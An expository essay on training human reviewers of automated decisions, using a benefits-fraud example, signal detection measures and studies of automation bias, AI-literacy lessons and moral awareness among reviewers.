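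The ICO's advice on preparing staff, *Task 5*, is more statistical. It recommends teaching the basics of machine learning, the uncertainty in every prediction, indicators such as confidence intervals and error bars, and how different measures of error can conflict. In the example of the 10,000 claims, the error rate is 5% among honest claimants but 73% among flags, and both figures count the same 490 wrongly flagged people. *Task 5* also gives distrust as much attention as over-reliance, and recommends showing staff examples of what such systems do well. TechDispatch's list includes a sample of the system's failures but none of its successes, and an officer who practised only on failures might start dismissing correct flags.

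*Task 5* is weaker on practice. It doesn't mention the controls or the procedure for an override, and a course could satisfy it by teaching staff what a confidence interval is without ever showing them their own system's error rate. But it stresses that a prediction rests on patterns across a population, and that staff must weigh it against the circumstances of the person concerned. In the benefits example, the officer starts from 27% and should adjust the figure up or down based on the file.

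A later ICO draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives a shorter list, expecting reviewers to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. ADGM's *Data Subject Rights*, a brochure from Abu Dhabi's financial centre, suggests training them to identify situations in which the system could be misleading or incorrect "and explain why". Explaining why demands more than recognising a failure from a list, and it would help reviewers with failures that are not yet listed.

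### Building a lesson

Showing officers the 27% figure on a slide is a start, but they also have to recognise wrong flags in real files. TechDispatch cites research in which direct exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), suggests building this exposure into the software through a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs. The deployer records how staff respond, both before the system goes live and as a training exercise. The mode should work only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live work could harm someone.

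In AESIA's example exercise for a benefits system, the official sees a proposed payment that is out of line with a family's income and needs, and has to mark it as wrong and enter the right range. Anyone who knows the benefit rules could catch this error without knowing anything about the system, so the exercise tests vigilance more than technical awareness. Better practice cases would include the errors that this particular model makes, such as flags on outliers. They should also include errors that take some understanding to detect, because most of Beck and colleagues' participants missed those.

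The mix of practice cases also matters, because if every output is wrong, an officer can score full marks by rejecting everything. A set of 30 flagged files, eight fraudulent and 22 honest, would roughly match the real proportion of 27% and let officers see for themselves how often a flag is right. Missed frauds are so rare that officers would have to read about 470 unflagged files to find one, so the trainer has to add some and tell officers that they are much rarer at work.

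Officers learn more about their own habits if they judge each file before they see the system's output. They write down a decision, see the output, and then keep or change what they wrote. If an officer abandons a correct decision for a wrong output, the trainer has observed automation bias. The pathology experiment with tumour cells used much the same method. TechDispatch recommends this order for live work too, where time allows. It is harder to arrange with flags than with scores, because an officer who receives only flagged claims already knows the system's answer when the file arrives. The trainer can mix in unflagged files and hide which are which.

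After each case, officers need to find out whether they were right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) distinguishes four review outcomes that would be useful as feedback: the reviewer corrected a machine error, accepted one, needlessly changed a correct output, or referred an unclear case to someone else. An officer who mostly accepts errors needs more practice with cases the system gets wrong, while one who mostly changes correct outputs may need to see how reliable a flag is. Either way, the trainer should also point to the evidence in the file that showed the right answer, or the officer learns only whether they were right.

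Such feedback requires cases with a known right answer. Everyday work rarely provides them, because an honest claimant who is refused and never appeals looks like a fraudster who has given up. Earlier officers' decisions are a poor substitute, since a new officer would learn to repeat their mistakes. Files settled by a full investigation or an appeal are safer, although a larger share of them are disputed claims than in everyday work.

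Reviewers' training also goes out of date. AESIA advises paying special attention to training and evaluation when the model or its data is updated. An update may change the share of flags that are correct and which people are wrongly flagged, so an officer who learned the old model's weaknesses could look for errors in the wrong files.

### Explanations and unwarranted trust

The reasons that many systems display for their outputs may be a poor basis for training reviewers. TechDispatch warns that such explanations mostly clarify routine decisions and may not reveal that a case lies outside what the model can handle. A coherent explanation can also make a flawed model look sound. In a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, which TechDispatch summarises, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short vignettes. Their choices became significantly less accurate when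 a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

The benefits example suggests why. Suppose the system lists reasons with a flag, such as a recent change of bank account and an address shared with another claimant. These may accurately explain why the model flagged the claim, but the system can produce similar reasons for all 490 wrong flags as well as the 180 right ones. Unless the reasons differ between the two groups, the officer learns nothing new from them about whether the claimant is honest, though they may still make the flag more persuasive.

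Other research is more favourable. TechDispatch cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), whose results suggest that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias, especially when the task is difficult, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from being right. It also cites Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that explanations can increase over-reliance. Simplicity alone doesn't make an explanation helpful, as the explanations that misled the clinicians were simple too. Whether an explanation helps may depend on whether it gives the reviewer something to check. For example, "Shares an address with another claimant" is useful if the officer looks up the other claimant and finds a sister in the same flat, but harmful if the officer treats it as a second piece of evidence against the claimant.

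*Task 5* could make this worse, because it recommends training staff to justify outcomes to the people affected with clear and well-founded arguments, drawing on the factors behind the system's output. People who are refused deserve reasons, but an officer who practises only on correct outputs may learn to defend whatever the system produces. Some practice cases should therefore pair a wrong output with a plausible explanation, and the officer should have to identify which fact in the file would show that the output is wrong.

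## Does technical training help reviewers catch errors?

A deployer that trains its reviewers usually hopes they will reject more wrong outputs. They may do so because they have become better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, or because they now reject more outputs overall. To find out which, the deployer has to test them on both correct and wrong outputs.

### Discernment and readiness to reject

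Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects, and F the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. The theory assumes that wrong outputs look worse to the reviewer on average, though some right outputs look worse than some wrong ones. It also assumes that the reviewer rejects every output that looks worse than a cutoff.

Suppose the impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on d′/2 for wrong outputs and on −d′/2 for right ones, and the cutoff lies at c. Then z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Solving for the two unknowns gives a measure of discernment and a measure of readiness to reject:

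d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A reviewer with a d′ of 0 rejects correct outputs as often as wrong ones. A reviewer with a lower c is more willing to reject outputs, and one with a c of 0 is as likely to accept a wrong output as to reject a correct one.

Suppose a reviewer rejects 40% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones before a course, and 60% and 15% after it. The course has made the reviewer more suspicious (c falls from 0.95 to 0.39) and, if anything, slightly less discerning (d′ falls from 1.39 to 1.29). A trainer who tested only wrong outputs would call the course a success.

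Making reviewers more suspicious of flags can still be worthwhile, depending on how many flags are wrong. In the benefits example, where 490 of 670 flags are wrong, this reviewer would pay 98 more honest claimants and 18 more fraudulent ones. If only 67 of the flags were wrong, the reviewer would pay about 13 more honest claimants and about 60 more fraudulent ones. An agency that wants the first result can get it without a course by instructing officers to demand stronger evidence before they refuse anyone.

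*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested ways of displaying AI advice, and the two measures ranked the displays differently. With one display, participants rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice and 32.2% of the right advice. With another, they rejected 35.4% and 22.6%. Participants caught more errors with the first display, but d′ was slightly lower (about 0.31 against 0.38). The displays mainly changed how often people followed the advice.

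Both measures need a fair number of cases per reviewer. A reviewer who sees four wrong outputs can score only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. Values of d′ and c calculated from a group's averages, like those for the two displays, avoid this problem but are approximate, because a group can include both very trusting and very suspicious people.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

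*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to write prompts for them, and how to evaluate their output critically. Most reviewers are likely to get less instruction than this.

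Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for a case, conventional reference sources, or both. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments then graded the answers on the possible diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

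Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. They ranked the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

These averages understate the harm in the three cases that contained errors, because they also include three cases that didn't. If the two groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points across all six means a gap of about 23 points on the cases with errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, so the averages also include some physicians who never looked at the bad advice.

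Because every participant in the trial was trained, it shows that bias remains after 20 hours of training but not whether training reduces it. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points, in which case the course cut the loss by about half, or they might have lost the same 14, in which case it had no effect. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial with 60 physicians, leaves the same question open because all 60 had AI training too.

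The trial also had no group working without AI, which makes the 14-point gap harder to interpret. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis unaided might get it right with correct advice and still miss it with flawed advice. That difference adds to the gap, even though the flawed advice did not change the physician's answer. Some of the gap between Qazi and colleagues' two groups is therefore probably help that one group missed, rather than automation bias in the strict sense. The pathology experiment with tumour cells avoided this problem by recording each participant's own answer first.

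The scores cannot be converted into d′ because they measure the quality of a physician's reasoning, not how many outputs the physician accepted and rejected. A physician who distrusted all six recommendations might have scored well on the three flawed cases and badly on the other three.

### A second opinion on the screen

If bias survives training, a deployer could try to reduce it when reviewers make decisions. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested on-screen prompts with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026. Participants needed at least 10 hours of structured, hands-on training in using ChatGPT or a similar model.

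This time every physician received flawed advice. They again reviewed six cases, now with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained clinically significant errors. The treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, which, like a warning label, was meant to set general expectations. They also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, both derived from the average of three language models from different families. The control group saw only the recommendations.

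Qazi and colleagues report that the physicians who saw the prompts scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit could therefore be barely noticeable or nearly as large as the loss in the earlier trial. The 7.6-point estimate is about half that loss, but the comparison is loose because the trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT.

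The traffic light gave physicians new evidence about each case, which a general warning about AI does not. Physicians could have improved by checking poorly rated cases more carefully or by simply following the light. Following it may help the patient, but a physician who does so relies on several other machines instead of the first, and would lose the benefit once the light was switched off. The trial also tested both prompts together, so the benchmark figure may have had no effect.

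The method depends on the additional models making different mistakes from the first one. When all the models make the same mistake, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong answer and has another reason to accept it. A benefits agency would run this risk if it built a second fraud model from the same past case files as the first, because both models would probably misclassify the same unusual claimants.

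An overall score also does not show whether physicians rejected more of the wrong advice, accepted more of the right advice, or both. Because both groups were trained, the trial measures only what prompts add to training. Measuring the effect of the training itself requires a comparison with untrained people.

### Lessons compared with no lesson

Comparisons of people with and without technical training have mostly involved students and other lay people. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read either a lesson on ChatGPT or a control text. The lesson explained how ChatGPT predicts text, what its limitations are and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The control text contained only a general introduction. The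 pupils then solved eight mathematical puzzles. Each puzzle came with a recommendation from ChatGPT, and four of the eight recommendations were wrong.

Pupils who read the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also ignored 36.8% of the right recommendations, compared with 19.1%, a statistically significant difference. By these averages, the lesson roughly halved discernment, from a d′ of 0.73 to 0.37, and made pupils much more inclined to reject recommendations. With only 36 pupils in the analysis, the fall in d′ may be chance, but the experiment gives no sign that the lesson improved discernment.

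Puppart and Aru excluded five participants who had read the lesson in under 30 seconds. This should have made the lesson look more effective, because the remaining lesson group may have been more diligent than the control group. The lesson group still accepted nearly half the wrong answers.

Pupils in the two groups together rejected 69 wrong recommendations but found the right solution themselves in only 22 of those cases. Rejecting a wrong output is enough to correct it when an officer can only approve or decline a payment, but an officer who has to work out the right amount of benefit also needs the skill to do the calculation.

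A longer lesson with practice seems to have done better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, judging the answer, and revising the prompt or asking further questions. Two days later, they and a control group solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils didn't know that half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

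| Experiment | Group | Wrong items rejected (H) | Right items rejected (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru: ChatGPT's answers | General text | 44.1% | 19.1% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| | Lesson | 51.3% | 36.8% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Clerc and colleagues: suggested prompts | No workshop | 33.3% | 20.8% | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| | Workshop | 48.5% | 25.6% | 0.62 | 0.35 |

(The last two columns are calculated from the group averages.)

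The workshop pupils rejected more of the poor prompts and only slightly more of the good ones, so they seem both more suspicious and more discerning. The gain in discernment is uncertain, because Clerc and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the workshop's effects on poor and good prompts. Other results also suggest better discernment, however. Pupils who had accepted a poor prompt asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time after the workshop, compared with 27.9% without it. Their verdicts on the chatbot's answers also depended more on whether the prompt had been good, which Clerc and colleagues interpret as a sign of more accurate judgement.

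The comparison is weaker than a randomised one because the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the workshop and control groups may have differed beforehand. In addition, 27 pupils who attended the workshop were absent on the day of the test. Even so, the contrast with the Estonian lesson is plausible. The Estonian pupils spent about four minutes reading about ChatGPT's mistakes, whereas the French pupils spent two hours in the workshop and practised deciding what to do about an answer.

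Some very short texts have worked. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute text reduced both the acceptance of wrong advice and the rejection of right advice, which would mean that discernment rose. They also cite Chiang and Yin (2021), who reduced over-reliance with a short warning that a model performs worse on data unlike the data it was built from. That warning gave people some idea of which cases to doubt. A general statement that AI makes mistakes applies equally to every case, so it can lower c but doesn't help anyone raise d′.

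Other attempts fit this explanation. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from the research centre TRR 318 at Paderborn University, describes experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with increasingly poor advice. Urging participants to distrust the advice did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared several ways of helping people who use language models, and found that these methods reduced over-reliance but generally failed to make reliance more appropriate.

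An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a tutorial made no significant difference overall, but participants who had overestimated their own performance relied on AI more appropriately afterwards, while those who had underestimated themselves did worse. Some of this pattern could have appeared without a tutorial, because people who overestimate themselves on a first test have often had an unlucky score and tend to do better on the next one anyway. The result may therefore not justify a deployer's decision to teach only the overconfident.

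Trainees' self-reports are a poor substitute for these tests. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. The 141 people who did it rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, against 51.4 for 133 people who did not, but these ratings don't measure whether they catch more errors. The Estonian pupils who read the lesson also felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. Clerc and colleagues found that self-ratings did not reliably predict what pupils did.

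Experience with AI gained outside a course seems to involve a similar trade-off. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people with AI experience were misled by wrong advice less often than others (32.3% against 40.2%), but were also slightly less willing to switch to a correct suggestion. They had chosen to gain that experience, so they may have differed in other ways too.

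### Meeting failures during training

Older experiments on industrial automation tested whether experiencing a system's failures helps more than hearing about them. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), 24 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automatic aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and a graph of recent readings, but they had to click to see each reading, which disappeared after ten seconds. They also had two other tasks to do at the same time.

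The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and warned them to check it. For half of the students, the aid raised no alarm for two faults out of ten during training, and these students received feedback on which faults they had detected. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly throughout.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard about failures, 80% also missed it, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced failures in training. The groups were small, about eight students out of ten and two out of eleven, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. When the aid missed another fault later, 22.2% of the first group and 18.2% of the second overlooked it. The first group had evidently learned from one failure during the test what the second had learned in training.

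If a deployer leaves reviewers to learn this on the job, a reviewer's first mistake harms a real person, and the reviewer may never find out about it.

For the last fault, which tested wrongful acceptance, the aid raised an alarm but gave a false diagnosis. 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, in almost equal proportions in the two groups. Experience of missed alarms had led students to watch the system more closely when all seemed well (about 19 clicks for information a minute, against 14), but not to check diagnoses more thoroughly. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which students who had met false diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch more closely between alarms.

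Officers who check fraud flags need practice on wrong flags, because practice on missed frauds would do little to stop them confirming wrong ones. Even practice on wrong flags may help only with the kinds of error it covers. Officers who have practised on claimants with unusual histories, for example, might not notice an error caused by age bands. No one should assume a broader effect until a test has shown one.

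The study also suggests how training might improve discernment instead of only making reviewers more suspicious. Students who spotted the false diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, while those who fell for it had looked at 49%. Checking takes time, but it gives a reviewer grounds for accepting right outputs as well as for rejecting wrong ones. Bahner and colleagues did not measure how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so nobody can calculate d′ from their results.

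Later experiments from the same laboratory varied how long people used an aid before it failed. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that failures influenced people's behaviour more strongly than good experiences did. That is encouraging for trainers, who have to use a few planted failures to offset the effect of months of correct outputs.

Skitka and colleagues used flight simulators to study automation bias in aviation. One experiment had 80 student volunteers, half of whom had an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that volunteers relying solely on the instruments responded far more reliably. Another experiment compared crews with people working alone. According to the summary in *Check the box!* (2023), participants who were taught about automation bias and told to verify the system did better than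 both a control group and participants who were only prompted to verify. Crews were as prone to the bias as individuals, which is another point against relying on a second reviewer.

*Check the box!* also reports its own experiment, on a task much closer to a reviewer's. Participants chose job applicants using a dashboard that recommended candidates. Reading that the system could make errors led participants to check its recommendations more intensively, but reading that they were responsible for the decision did not. Participants who checked more intensively tended to choose better applicants. Those who had read about errors rated their own decisions as better, but the experiment did not establish that the information improved their decisions.

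Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The aviation results fit this if "prevented" means eliminated. Participants who learned about the bias did better than the rest, but nobody claims they became immune. It is useful for a deployer to know how many errors remain after training, which it can learn only by testing its own reviewers on its own system.

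### Checking that confirms a wrong answer

If training works by making people check more, its success depends on how they use what they find. In the spacecraft experiment, a fifth of the students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis and carried out the wrong repair had first looked at every reading they needed to prove the diagnosis false.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, is a likely reason reviewers miss errors. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied it in people judging answers from GPT-4, an AI model. All participants knew the model was usually but not always right. In one of the two studies, they read its long answers and then researched the questions online, half of them with guidance from the model on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research,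 even when the answers were wrong.

Telling officers to check an algorithm's output can backfire. An officer who believes that a flagged claimant is dishonest will easily find suspicious details, and will end up more certain about refusing the claim and better able to defend the refusal. A course could teach officers to ask what they would expect to see in the file if the flag were wrong, and to look for that first.

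Recchia and colleagues tried something similar in their other study, giving 192 people questions that were hard for non-specialists and that the model answered correctly 75% of the time. Half the participants read arguments for both possible answers before they discussed the question with the model. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. Since the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, a loss of accuracy one-third as large on its correct answers would cancel the gain. Considering the opposite view seems to have done more to make people reject the model's answers than to help them tell which ones were wrong.

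Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the success could have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's answer. The advantage came from knowledge that the model lacked, and they expect it to shrink as models improve.

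This is consistent with Bainbridge's argument, which implies that review works best when reviewers have evidence of their own. It also affects how a deployer should divide course time. Learning to check an employer's records or apply the rule on second addresses gives an officer an independent way to check a flag. General training on how language models or fraud models work helps with this only if the officer learns which flags to doubt.

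### How long the effects lasted

Among the studies that report the time between training and testing, the longest gap was two days, in Clerc and colleagues' experiment. None of these studies followed trainees through months of ordinary work, when they may forget what they learned.

| Study | Design | Outcome | Duration of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues, 2025 trial | 44 trained physicians, randomised to correct or partly flawed advice | 14.0 points lower with flawed advice | Not a test of training; one session of 75 minutes |
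| Qazi and colleagues, 2026 trial | 72 trained physicians, randomised to advice with or without prompts | 7.6 points higher with prompts | Measured only while the prompts were on the screen |
| Puppart and Aru | 36 pupils, randomised to a lesson or a general text | No clear fall in wrong answers accepted; more right answers ignored | Tested immediately |
| Clerc and colleagues | 116 pupils, whole classes with or without a workshop, not randomised | More poor prompts rejected and more follow-up questions | Present after two days; not tested later |
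| *Knowing About Knowing* | Participants tested before and after a tutorial | No overall change; better for overestimators, worse for underestimators | Not tested over time |
| Bahner and colleagues | 24 students, with or without missed alarms in training | Fewer missed faults; no effect on following a false diagnosis | Present at the first failure; no difference left at the second, once both groups had met one |
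| *Check the box!* | Participants choosing job applicants, with or without information about system errors | More checking; higher ratings of their own decisions | Tested in the same experiment only |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 192 people, randomised to read arguments for both answers or not | More accurate when the model was wrong; no overall advantage | Not a test of training; measured during the task |

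## Moral awareness: seeing what a decision does to people

The training experiments mostly measured whether people caught wrong outputs. An officer could catch nearly all of them while treating each file as a puzzle, without considering that a claimant who doesn't get an advance may have no money for food until the first benefit payment arrives. Moral awareness means noticing that a decision affects someone's interests or rights, and that one shares responsibility for it. An officer can notice one without the other. She might know what a refusal does to a family but regard it as the model's doing, or accept that the decision is hers but think of it only as closing a case.

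### Noticing, judging, wanting and acting

Psychologists often describe moral behaviour with a model that James Rest developed in the 1980s. Rest wanted to know what has to happen in people's minds before they behave morally, as *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* explains. His model has four components, applied below to a benefits officer reviewing a doubtful fraud flag.

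| Rest's component | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Moral sensitivity | The officer realises that a refusal could leave a family without food | The officer sees only a form with a missing entry |
| Moral judgement | The officer concludes that the evidence is too weak to justify that | The officer thinks any inconsistency justifies a refusal |
| Moral motivation | The officer puts this ahead of the day's target | The officer agrees that a refusal would be wrong but wants to clear the queue |
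| Moral character | The officer overrides the flag, although a manager will ask why | The officer means to override it but gives in when the manager objects |

Moral awareness is close to Rest's moral sensitivity, which Jordan (2007), in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, reports that he defined as awareness of how one's actions affect others and of the different responses available. For a reviewer, knowing the available responses is largely a technical matter of controls and procedures. The definition should instead include shared responsibility, because a reviewer can always blame the machine for the decision.

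There is some evidence that the components are separate. *The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013) compared measures of all four in five cohorts of dental students, 385 people in total. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.34, and at the highest of these, one score accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. Inconsistent scoring can also lower correlations, though, and the original raters of the sensitivity test disagreed so often that the researchers had to rescore a sample of 120 students. Jordan reports an older study in which sensitivity and judgement had a correlation of 0.51 among first-year dental students, but 0.24, which was not statistically significant, among more advanced students. Sensitivity and judgement probably overlap, but a deployer can't infer one from the other.

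Good moral judgement does not guarantee good conduct either. According to Jordan, it explains only about 10–15% of the variation in moral behaviour. A reviewer who argues well about moral dilemmas in a classroom may still fail to recognise one when reviewing a case.

*Learning ethical sensitivity through authentic legal experience* calls sensitivity a prerequisite for ethical reasoning, but Jordan points out that nobody has demonstrated a fixed sequence, and reasoning can also affect what people notice. An officer who has already decided that a claimant is lying may stop thinking about what a refusal would do to her.

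How well people notice moral issues also varies from case to case. *Chinese insurance agents in "bad barrels"* cites Reynolds, who treats moral sensitivity as an ability and moral awareness as the result of using it in a particular situation. An officer may have the ability and still miss what is at stake in the fortieth file of the day.

### Empathy, obedience and intentions

Rest believed that all moral thought involves some feeling, and many researchers have included empathy in their definitions of moral sensitivity. Jordan found that others define it only as recognizing a moral issue, while a third group also requires people to consider the issue important.

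Her opening example shows why the choice of definition matters. A recall coordinator at Ford studied photographs of a burnt-out Pinto in which several people had died, and voted against recalling the model, whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear collision. He later wrote that concern for people's safety had woken him at night when he started the job, but that it had faded until he considered their lives with detachment. He had noticed that people were dying, so he had lost his moral sensitivity only if the definition includes feeling as well as recognition. If it includes recognition alone, something else had failed.

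The narrower definition is more useful to a deployer because it separates problems that need different remedies. A trainer can tell an officer what a refusal does to a family, but an officer who already knows this and has become numb to it may need a smaller caseload or different work. The narrower definition also doesn't require officers to feel distress over every file, which few people could bear for long.

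Experience may affect what people notice as well as what they feel. *Moral sensitivity in business* describes a study in which Jordan gave managers and academics ambiguous stories. Compared with the academics, the managers were less likely to detect moral issues than business ones, perhaps because they had spent years dealing with business problems. Similarly, an officer whose manager has long counted closed files may be more likely than a newcomer to think about the backlog and less likely to think about the family a decision affects.

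Moral awareness also differs from following rules conscientiously. Bandura (2002), in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, distinguishes a sense of duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions. A person can have a strong sense of duty and feel no accountability for those effects, and Bandura thinks such people serve a harmful organisation most effectively. A reviewer who completes every step of the procedure may therefore have an excellent record without ever having thought about a claimant.

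Fitting intentions, the fourth of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective review, correspond mainly to Rest's moral motivation. TechDispatch describes them as a commitment to address risks while considering the interests of everyone involved, both individually and collectively. Such intentions achieve little without moral awareness, because an officer may sincerely want to protect honest claimants and still overlook the harm in a particular file. The racist admissions reviewer in Sterz and colleagues' example knows whom he is harming but lacks fitting intentions, so his awareness does not protect them.

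### The tracing condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven connect moral awareness with technical awareness. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what it would take for people to remain in control of, and responsible for, what an autonomous weapon does. They give two necessary conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, two things:

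- what the system can do and what effects its use may have;
- that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them, such as blame, because of those effects.

The same person must both understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them meets both requirements, even though none has bad intentions.

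A benefits agency could easily end up in the same position. In the 10,000-claim example, an analyst may know that 73% of flags are wrong but assume that officers catch the mistakes. The officers accept that each refusal is their decision but believe that nine flags in ten are right. Either an ethics course for the analyst or a statistics course for the officers would be enough to solve the problem.

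The word "tracing" comes from cases in which responsibility goes back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise hold that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to, and that designers should make this check possible. A reviewer who learns on the first day that each case gets thirty seconds should object then, before any harm occurs.

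### Why awareness could matter without better accuracy

The tracing condition suggests an argument for moral awareness that doesn't depend on reviewers catching more errors. The first two premises come from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, and the rest extend their account to reviewers.

1. When a system's decisions can seriously harm people, human beings should keep meaningful control over it.
2. They have such control only if at least one person understands both what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.
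3. The reviewer is often the only person who looks at an individual's case before the decision takes effect.
4. So, when a decision depends on the facts of that case, the reviewer should be the person with this understanding.
5. A reviewer can lack the moral half of this understanding and still make as many correct decisions as one who has it.
6. Therefore, a reviewer's moral awareness matters even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

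Two equally accurate officers may refuse the same claim but treat the claimant differently. The one who realises what the refusal means for the claimant explains the reason, mentions the right to appeal and checks whether another payment is available. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog in 2023, makes a similar point about loans. An applicant can ask a human adviser for reasons and, if the reasons are poor, complain to the adviser's supervisor or a regulator. This works only if the adviser feels answerable for the decision and gives a reason rather than saying "the computer said no".

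The move from the second premise to the fourth can be challenged because the tracing condition leaves open who must have the understanding. A manager who knows the model's weaknesses and accepts responsibility for them could satisfy it while the reviewers just follow instructions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves accept that people can control a system without being close to its effects in time or space. But the manager has not read the file and cannot explain why this particular claimant was unconvincing. So without morally aware reviewers, an agency can keep control of its system as a whole but would struggle to answer for individual decisions.

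A claimant might also reply that a correct decision matters more than a reviewer's state of mind. In *Don't blame me*, 274 participants oversaw a drone in ten emergencies, and an AI left them six, four, two or one of six possible actions. Participants with only one option made the most accurate decisions, but felt less responsible than the others after a final crash that no action could have prevented. Many passengers would prefer the accuracy, but the experiment guaranteed this result because the AI never removed the correct action in the nine scored rounds. If an AI sometimes removed the correct action, people left with one option would have to carry out its mistakes.

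The experiment also found no significant difference in accuracy or felt responsibility between participants given two, four and six options. A deployer can apparently remove bad options without making reviewers feel less responsible, as long as they still have a real choice. Participants in every group could also reject all the actions, but they rarely did, and it did nothing to save the drone. Those with one option therefore had almost no influence over the outcome, so they may have been right to feel less responsible, and their answers don't show that the display blinded them to a responsibility they had.

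### How automation can weaken moral awareness

Reviewers may feel too little responsibility even when they have a real choice. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm they cause. The screen keeps the affected person out of sight. Users may also come to treat the computer as the agent making the decision, or as an authority they would be presumptuous to contradict.

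One of Cummings's examples is APACHE, a tool that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers intended doctors only to consult it. But because its recommendations have been consistently accurate, she fears that overworked staff could follow them by default and tell themselves that the computer had turned off the life support. If she is right, improving a system's accuracy can weaken the moral awareness of the people who check it. APACHE also predicts outcomes better for groups than for individuals, but doctors have to make decisions about individual patients.

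Cummings relates the moral buffer to Bandura's concept of moral disengagement. Bandura argues that people normally refrain from harming others because they would condemn themselves for it, but that they have many ways to switch off this self-censure. Disengagement happens in the person's mind, whereas a moral buffer is an object or process, such as an interface, that makes it easier.

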